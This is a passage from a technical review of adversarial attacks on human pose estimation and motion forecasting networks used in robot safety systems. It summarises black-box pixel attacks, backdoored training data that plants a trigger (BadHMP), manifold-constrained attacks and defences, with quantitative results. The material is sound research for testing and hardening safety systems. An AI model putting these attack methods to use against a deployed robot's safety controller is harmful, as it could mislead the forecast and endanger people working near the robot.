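*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that such an attack might target. Two cameras film a person near a robot. One network finds the joints in each image, and the system combines the two views into three-dimensional positions. Another network forecasts the movement, and a safety controller lets the robot continue only if its planned path avoids everywhere the person might be before the robot can stop.

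To change joint coordinates directly, an attacker would have to break into the software between the pose detector and the forecaster. The attacks by Medina and Loh also require the forecaster's weights. Someone with that much access could probably replace the forecast itself, which would be simpler and do more harm. Direct attacks on coordinates are therefore more useful for measuring how sensitive a forecaster is than for describing what an intruder would do.

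A more realistic attacker would alter the images. Mroczek and Kepski (2026) did this to sports videos in *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition*. Their attack needs no access to the pose detector's weights or gradients. It adds different variations of noise to a frame, runs the detector on each, and keeps the one that moves the detected joints furthest from their positions in the clean frame. It then repeats the search and uses the result as the starting point for the next frame. The colour values changed by about 8 on a 255-step scale, similar to the standard limit for attacks on CIFAR-10.

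They scored the poses with a similarity measure that is 1 when two poses match exactly and falls towards 0 as the joints move apart, relative to the person's size. The attack lowered the average score by 0.08 to 0.15 across four detectors. A network that recognises actions from the detected joints then lost 6 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. With a detector based on ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 79.0% to 72.9%, while random noise within the same size limit lowered it only to 78.1%.

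Altered pixels can disturb a later network that relies on the first one's output. But Mroczek and Kepski tested two-dimensional poses and an action classifier, not a forecaster. Their search also runs the detector up to 902 times per frame. An attacker could do that for recorded video, but attacking a live camera at 25 frames per second could take more than 22,000 runs per second.

An attacker with access to the detector's weights can shift the estimated three-dimensional joints much further than the attacks on forecasters required. *Unveiling Hidden Vulnerabilities in Digital Human Generation via Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that altered images raised one body estimator's average joint error on 3DPW from 82.7 to 108.2 mm. The estimated joints must therefore have moved by at least 25 mm on average, over twenty times the shift that nearly doubled siMLPe's error.

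An attack on joint coordinates moves every joint in a particular direction in every frame. An attacker who could change only the pixels would have less control, because they could produce only errors that the detector can be induced to make. Those errors might have little effect on the forecast, just as much of the detector's ordinary noise has little effect. In principle, an attacker who knew both networks could compute the gradient of the forecast error with respect to the pixels and use it to search for perturbations that fool the whole chain. Testing such an attack would reveal far more about the danger to real systems than further attacks on coordinates would.

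Xu, Wang and Chang (2024), in *BadHMP*, studied an attacker who can instead tamper with the training data. They altered some training sequences so that the joints of one limb followed a set pattern, and replaced the future movement in those sequences with one they chose. A forecaster trained on this data works normally until the pattern appears in its input, then predicts the chosen movement. Because the attack plants a weakness during training, it does not show how fragile an ordinary forecaster is. Xu and colleagues noted that only a few studies had examined attacks on networks that take skeletons as input.

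Safety systems can allow for forecasting errors, but usually only for errors like those in the data used to calibrate them. Thumm and colleagues surround each forecast joint with a sphere large enough to contain the true position with a chosen probability, based on errors measured on separate calibration data. For their test conditions, they bound the rate of dangerous failures at 9.5 per ten million hours. The guarantee requires new inputs to come from the same distribution as the calibration data, but an adversarial perturbation is chosen to produce errors that are rare in such data. Their system also monitors for unusual inputs and falls back on earlier forecasts when it finds one, so an attacker would have to mislead the forecaster without triggering the monitor.

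## Which explanations fit human motion forecasting

Most explanations of adversarial examples come from research on image classifiers. Attacks on motion forecasting models provide evidence about some of them, although the researchers set out to measure vulnerability rather than explain it.

### What changes when the output is a forecast

A classifier's answer changes abruptly at a decision boundary, so a perturbation either succeeds or fails. A forecast is a list of joint positions, which usually change gradually as the input changes. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) points out that regression, the prediction of numbers rather than classes, has no natural margins. The paper defines an adversarial example as the input within the perturbation budget that moves the output furthest. Any forecaster that responds to its input has adversarial examples in this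 sense, so what matters is how far the forecast moves.

Boundary tilting and the dimpled manifold model explain why a decision boundary lies close to the data, so they don't apply directly to motion forecasters, which have no decision boundary. The proofs for random networks show that a small step can flip the sign of an output, but the sign of a joint position has no special meaning. Explanations based on steep slopes carry over more easily. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, attribute attacks on regression networks to numerical instability, meaning that small input changes can cause large output changes. They added a training penalty that encourages stability and found that it worked better than earlier defences. But instability is close to a restatement of the problem, and it remains to be explained why training produces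 unstable forecasters.

Forecasting also differs in that several futures may be plausible. A person walking towards a junction could turn left or right, but the recording contains only one turn. The attack studies measure the distance from the recorded future, so a forecast of the other turn counts as a large error. *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness for pedestrian forecasts in two ways, one for the optimal prediction and one for all possible predictions. A model could meet only the first definition if a perturbation left its best path in place but moved the others.

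### How much damage simple extrapolation predicts

A forecaster that assumes constant velocity takes the last position and adds k times the last step, where k is the number of frames ahead:

forecast = x_T + k(x_T − x_{T−1}) = (1 + k)x_T − k·x_{T−1}.

If an attacker shifts the last position by δ and the one before it by −δ, the forecast k frames ahead moves by (1 + 2k)δ. At 25 frames per second, 400 milliseconds is 10 frames, so shifting each position by 5 mm moves the forecast by 105 mm, even though this model has no hidden units or learned parameters.

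Random noise also has a large effect. If each position has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the forecast's noise has a standard deviation of √((1 + k)² + k²)·σ, or about 15σ at 400 milliseconds. Deliberately chosen shifts are only 1.4 times as harmful as random noise of the same size, because only two positions contribute to each forecast coordinate. The factor was about 55 for a linear classifier of CIFAR-10 images, where thousands of inputs contributed to the score.

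An error that stays the same in every frame has a much smaller effect, because it leaves the last step unchanged and moves the forecast only by its own size. Pose detectors make many errors of this kind. Extrapolation alone could therefore explain much of why attacks do more damage than detector noise.

*Physics-constrained Attack against Convolution-based Human Motion Prediction* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) evaluates attacks on four forecasters, and its results let us compare trained networks with this simple model. The smallest budget on Human3.6M allowed each coordinate to change by about 3.3 mm on average, so a joint could move by up to 5.7 mm. The table shows how many millimetres of error an attack added when it had no penalties for unnatural movement. LTD is a graph network, TrajectoryCNN is a convolutional network, and HRI combines a graph network with attention. The constant-velocity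 column gives a calculated maximum for the same budget.

| Time ahead | Constant velocity | LTD | TrajectoryCNN | HRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 29 | 29 | 23 | 30 |
| 160 ms | 51 | 64 | 50 | 70 |
| 320 ms | 97 | 129 | 112 | 142 |
| 400 ms | 120 | 151 | 138 | 160 |
| 560 ms | 166 | 170 | 171 | 167 |
| 1 second | 291 | 153 | 174 | 137 |

Up to 560 milliseconds, the networks were between 0.8 and 1.5 times as sensitive as constant-velocity extrapolation. At one second, they were about half as sensitive. Duan and colleagues suggest that the networks have learned enough about human movement to avoid impossible forecasts, which would limit the error. The comparison is approximate because the budget varied with body size and the attack maximised the average error rather than the error at each moment. Even so, most of the error that the attack adds at short horizons would also occur with simple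 extrapolation.

### Which frames matter

The constant-velocity model also implies that an attack should work by changing the last two positions, since only these affect the model's forecast. At 400 milliseconds, the last position accounts for 52% of the worst-case shift and the one before it for 48%.

Duan and colleagues tested this directly by attacking only some of the ten frames that LTD and TrajectoryCNN take as input. For each partial attack, the table gives the error added at 400 milliseconds as a share of the error added by attacking all ten frames. These attacks included the penalties for unnatural movement.

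| Frames attacked | Constant velocity | LTD | TrajectoryCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| 4 to 6 | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| 7 to 9 | 48% | 50% | 44% |
| 10 | 52% | 44% | 41% |

HRI takes 50 frames as input. Attacking only the last two did 81% as much damage as attacking all 50. The 16 frames before those accounted for 13%, and the first 32 for about 4%.

We can also use these figures to check how close the networks are to linear. In a linear model with an L∞ budget, the effects of attacking separate parts of the input add up exactly to the effect of attacking the whole. Here the partial effects add up to 100% of the full effect for LTD, 98% for HRI and 84% for TrajectoryCNN. This suggests that all three networks are fairly close to linear within a few millimetres of a natural input, although the error is a distance, which is not linear, and the penalties complicate the comparison.

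The approximation fails for larger perturbations. Raising the budget fivefold multiplied the added error at 400 milliseconds by only 1.7 to 1.9 for these three models. The penalties may explain part of this, because they grow with the perturbation. But Medina and Loh used no penalties, and in their tests raising the budget tenfold multiplied siMLPe's added error by only 3.3.

When an attack can change every frame, it tends to change the last one most. Medina and Loh measured this for STS-GCN and MotionMixer on two datasets, and Duan and colleagues saw it in pictures of perturbed skeletons for every model they attacked. The networks' design contributes to this. LTD and TrajectoryCNN copy the last observed pose once for every future frame before processing the input, so a change to that pose enters the network many times. HRI compares the latest movement with earlier ones, so a small change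 at the end could also alter which earlier movements it uses.

Duan and colleagues argue that dependence on the last frames shows a poor understanding of the whole movement, and that a more robust model would use all the observed frames. But the latest position and velocity are the best guide to where a joint will be a few frames later. A forecaster that ignored them would be less accurate, so an accurate one is likely to be somewhat sensitive to changes in the last frames.

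A forecast that repeats the last pose is an extreme example. It moves only as far as the perturbation moves that pose, so at Duan and colleagues' smallest budget its error could rise by at most about 6 mm, a small fraction of the rise in LTD's error. It is much more robust only because it ignores velocity, which also makes it less accurate on clean inputs.

### Longer inputs and the number of dimensions

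A 50-frame input has 3,300 coordinates, five times as many as a 10-frame input. If fragility increased with the number of input coordinates, forecasters that take more frames should be easier to fool.

A simple calculation shows why the opposite can happen. Suppose a forecaster fits a straight line to all the observed positions of a joint coordinate and extends it 10 frames ahead. With 10 observed frames, shifting each position by up to 5 mm can move the forecast by at most 22 mm, compared with 105 mm for the constant-velocity model. With 50 frames, the maximum falls to 11 mm. The additional frames give the attacker more numbers to change, but they also reduce the weight on each frame. But a line fitted to 50 frames, or two seconds of movement, responds slowly when the person changes direction.

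Duan and colleagues trained LTD and TrajectoryCNN with both input lengths. On Human3.6M, the errors at 400 milliseconds, in millimetres, were:

| Model | Frames | No attack | Smallest budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTD | 10 | 61.3 | 154.6 | 220.6 |
| LTD | 50 | 66.7 | 100.8 | 192.0 |
| TrajectoryCNN | 10 | 60.6 | 208.0 | 328.1 |
| TrajectoryCNN | 50 | 58.6 | 193.3 | 382.9 |

At the smallest perturbation budget, the longer input reduced LTD's added error by almost two thirds and TrajectoryCNN's by 9%. It also mostly reduced the added error at this budget on the CMU and 3DPW datasets. For TrajectoryCNN on Human3.6M, the advantage disappeared at about three times the smallest budget, and at the largest budget, five times the smallest, the longer input made the attack more harmful.

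These results, like Tanay and Griffin's for linear classifiers, are evidence against explaining fragility by the number of dimensions alone. But a longer input doesn't guarantee protection. HRI took 50 frames as input but depended mainly on the last two, and the smallest attack raised its error more than LTD's, which took only ten frames.

According to the concentration theorems, most inputs lie close to an error, but applying the theorems to a forecaster requires a definition of error. A forecast is almost never exactly right, so the definition needs a threshold, such as missing the true position by more than 150 mm on average. A threshold of 60 mm would be close to the average error of good models 400 milliseconds ahead, so many forecasts on natural inputs would count as errors before any attack.

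The definition also needs a correct future for every possible input, because the theorems apply to all inputs around a natural one, but recordings provide a future only for movements that people made. The attack studies keep the original future as the correct answer, which is reasonable for shifts of a few millimetres but becomes doubtful as perturbations grow. If several futures are plausible, the definition must specify whether a forecast has to match one of them or cover them all.

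Even with a suitable definition, the concentration theorems may guarantee little about small perturbations. If 1% of the points on a sphere in 3,300 dimensions are errors, a typical point is at most about 4% of the radius from an error. In 20 dimensions, that limit rises to about 50%. Natural movement has far fewer degrees of freedom than coordinates, because joints move together and their positions change smoothly. Concentration could explain why shifts of a few millimetres do so much damage only if the effective dimension of natural movement were high.

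### Attacks that stay within natural movement

Natural human movement has a clearer data manifold than photographs do, because bones do not change length, joints bend only so far, and bodies cannot change speed instantly. A skeleton with 22 joints has 66 coordinates per frame, but its 21 fixed bone lengths leave only 45 degrees of freedom. Joint limits and smoothness restrict its movement further.

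If leaving the manifold were the main cause of fragility, attacks that obeyed these limits should mostly fail. Zheng, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (2020), using networks that recognise actions from moving skeletons. They kept bone lengths roughly constant and restricted changes to joint angles and speeds. Their attack fooled two networks every time with almost no violation of these limits.

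Diao, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *BASAR*, searched for adversarial examples exactly on the manifold. They counted a movement as on the manifold if every pose kept the original bone lengths and every joint stayed within its normal range. Their attack sees only the classifier's final answer and starts from a movement that the classifier already places in another class. It then repeats three steps:

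1. It tries a small random change that keeps the wrong answer, moving roughly sideways rather than towards the original movement.
2. It moves closer to the original for as long as the answer stays wrong.
3. It looks for the nearest movement with correct bone lengths, allowed joint angles and accelerations similar to the original's, and keeps as much of this correction as the wrong answer allows.

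The attack always fooled the classifier, but the adversarial motion it produced was not always on the manifold. *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to newer classifiers. The table combines both studies' results for attacks that could produce any wrong class.

| Classifier | On the manifold, HDM05 | On the manifold, NTU 60 |
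|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 99.6% | 4.7% |
| FR-HEAD | 93.2% | 10.8% |
| SGN | 60.5% | 29.0% |
| CTR-GCN | 45.0% | 2.2% |
| MS-G3D | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Diao and colleagues call on-manifold adversarial examples "rather common" in skeletal movement. That is true for some classifiers on HDM05, a clean motion-capture dataset, but not for MS-G3D or for most classifiers on NTU 60. NTU 60 is much noisier, so some of its original recordings may already break the limits.

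The attack should also leave the meaning of the movement unchanged. In a study with 50 people, participants chose between the original label and the classifier's wrong one, and picked the original 79.6% of the time. They picked it only 67.5% of the time on the adversarial examples for SGN, so some of those examples may have changed the action itself. When participants compared movements side by side, they saw no difference from the original in 94.6% of the on-manifold examples and 84.7% of the others.

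The closest evidence for forecasters comes from Duan and colleagues, who ran their attack with and without the penalties for unnatural movement. With the penalties, the attack added 63% as much error to LTD at 400 milliseconds as it did without them, 71% as much to TrajectoryCNN and 75% as much to HRI. In the attack on LTD, the penalties reduced the average change in bone length from 2.7 mm to 1.0 mm. Changes in bone length therefore explain only a small part of the damage to forecasters.

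The evidence about smoothness is weaker. The penalties reduced the average change in LTD's joint velocities from 6.1 mm to 1.1 mm per frame, but the average would also be 1.1 mm if the last of the nine steps changed by about 10 mm, nearly the most that the budget allows, and the other eight didn't change. An abrupt change in the last step would fit Duan and colleagues' observations that the perturbation was easiest to see in the last frame and that the skeleton appeared to shake in animations.

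If the perturbation were truly smooth, growing evenly from zero in the first of ten frames to 5 mm in the last, the constant-velocity model's forecast would move by about 11 mm instead of 105 mm. To find out whether smoothness weakens attacks on trained forecasters as much, researchers could test attacks that strictly limit how much the perturbation changes from each frame to the next.

#### Training on both kinds of example

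Diao and colleagues also trained action classifiers on a mixture of clean movements, on-manifold adversarial examples and off-manifold ones. They compared this with TRADES and with random-noise training adapted from Zheng and colleagues. The table shows accuracy on clean HDM05 movements, then accuracy under a 200-step attack with full access to the network.

| Training | ST-GCN | MS-G3D | SGN |
|---|---|---|---|
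| Ordinary | 87.2%, 0.6% | 94.4%, 1.5% | 94.1%, 22.6% |
| Random noise | 90.4%, 14.3% | 93.4%, 39.6% | 93.2%, 32.8% |
| TRADES | 85.8%, 65.8% | 90.0%, 84.3% | 91.2%, 36.5% |
| Mixed | 91.0%, 62.3% | 93.8%, 84.8% | 93.9%, 48.4% |

Mixed training gave about the same robustness as TRADES on two networks and more on SGN, with clean accuracy close to or above that of ordinary training. Its training examples came from a shorter version of the same attack, which may have helped it, but another attack gave similar results.

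Adding only on-manifold examples to the clean training movements raised ST-GCN's clean accuracy to 90.6%, while adding only off-manifold examples lowered it to 85.3%. Robust accuracy was similar, at 64.3% and 62.8%. These results agree with Stutz and colleagues' view that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary errors, which more natural data can correct.

Using this method for forecasting would require a correct future for each perturbed movement. An action usually keeps its label when the joints move slightly, but a walker whose last step is faster may end up further ahead. Duan and colleagues recommend adversarial training for forecasters but warn that their stronger attacks move the last pose so far that it no longer joins smoothly to the recorded future. Training on these perturbed movements with their recorded futures could teach a model incorrect rules of movement.

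### What a non-robust feature would be

The definition of useful and non-robust features by Ilyas and colleagues needs only a small change for regression. Let Y be the quantity to forecast, such as how far a wrist will move in the next 400 milliseconds, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. A feature f of the past movement x, scaled in the same way, is useful if the average of Y·f(x) is clearly positive. It is non-robust if perturbations within the budget can make that average negative.

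A joint's last step can meet this definition. An attacker who can shift each position by 5 mm can change the last step by 10 mm. Suppose the last step has a correlation of 0.9 with the future movement, and both follow a bell curve. If steps have a standard deviation of 20 mm, the worst attack lowers the correlation to about 0.5, so the feature is robust. If the standard deviation is 5 mm, the attack lowers it to −0.7, so the feature is non-robust. An attacker can therefore reverse the apparent direction of a slow movement but not of a fast one.

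Duan and colleagues found that their attack was much more effective on mild activities than on vigorous ones, as this calculation predicts. In one example, after the attack, every model they illustrated forecast that a sitting person would stand up. They noticed that the clean forecasts already showed the legs moving slightly upward, which the attack seemed to exaggerate.

Unlike the image features that Ilyas and colleagues described, which are hidden patterns that only networks use, velocity is something people also use to predict where someone is going. A small perturbation can make velocity misleading because the forecaster measures it over too short a time.

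#### A relabelling test for forecasters

Ilyas and colleagues got their strongest evidence by training a network on perturbed images whose labels looked wrong. A similar experiment could be run for forecasting.

1. Train a forecaster on ordinary movement.
2. For each past movement, choose a false future by a fixed rule, such as reversing the direction in which every joint goes on to move.
3. Shift the past joint positions by a few millimetres so that the forecast moves as far as possible towards the false future.
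4. Train a new forecaster on the perturbed movements paired with their false futures.
5. Test it on unperturbed movements with their true futures.

If the new forecaster learned from the visible movement, it would predict that people move backwards, and would do worse than a baseline that repeats the last pose. If it did better than that baseline, the perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict real movement. Choosing the false futures at random would be less informative, because traces of visible patterns could leak into the training data, as Goh found with images.

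A positive result could mean only that the new forecaster had learned the familiar rule that joints keep moving in the same direction, because the attack would probably change the last step to point towards the false future. To look for less obvious patterns, the experiment would have to leave the last few frames unchanged. That might reveal little, since attacks that changed only the first six of ten frames barely affected LTD or TrajectoryCNN.

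Neither Duan and colleagues nor Medina and Loh ran a relabelling test or checked whether perturbations made for one forecaster fool another, as the features account predicts. *STEP* (2025) tested models that forecast the paths of road users and found that attacks using different models were similarly successful overall. This suggests that these forecasters share weaknesses, but a shared dependence on the latest velocity could produce the same result without any hidden features.

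Superposition could also make forecasters fragile, since they may store many features of movement in a limited number of dimensions. Testing this would require measuring how those features overlap inside a forecaster, but the attack studies measured only inputs and outputs.

### Training data and random noise

Too little variety in the training data may also contribute. At the smallest budget, LTD's error at 400 milliseconds rose by 93 mm on Human3.6M, 61 mm on CMU and 38 mm on 3DPW. Duan and colleagues attribute the difference to the more vigorous and complex activities in CMU and 3DPW, and recommend training on more varied movement. However, they trained and tested each model on the same dataset, so the faster movements in the test data could have reduced the damage even if the training data had no effect.

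*STEP* reports a similar pattern for road users. Three of its four models lost less accuracy under attack when trained on Argoverse 2, a large and diverse dataset, than when trained on a smaller dataset of roundabouts. The fourth model, ADAPT, did not follow this pattern and was much less sensitive to small perturbations than the others. Model design therefore seems to matter as well as the amount and variety of data.

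*Breaking the Passive Learning Trap* describes a forecaster trained partly to restore randomly altered inputs. Removing this training raised the error on clean Human3.6M movements from 48.0 to 55.3 mm at 400 milliseconds, and from 92.4 to 98.3 mm at one second. The paper calls the random changes adversarial but reports no attack on the trained model.

Training with random noise might protect forecasters better than it protects image classifiers. In the constant-velocity model, adversarially chosen shifts are only 1.4 times as harmful as random ones. Training on noisy positions would encourage a model to average velocity over more frames, which reduces the error from both kinds of shift. The benefit may be limited, though. In Diao and colleagues' tests on action classifiers, ST-GCN trained with random noise kept 64.6% accuracy under a 50-step attack but only 14.3% under a 200-step attack.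 Tests on forecasters should therefore also include attacks with many steps.
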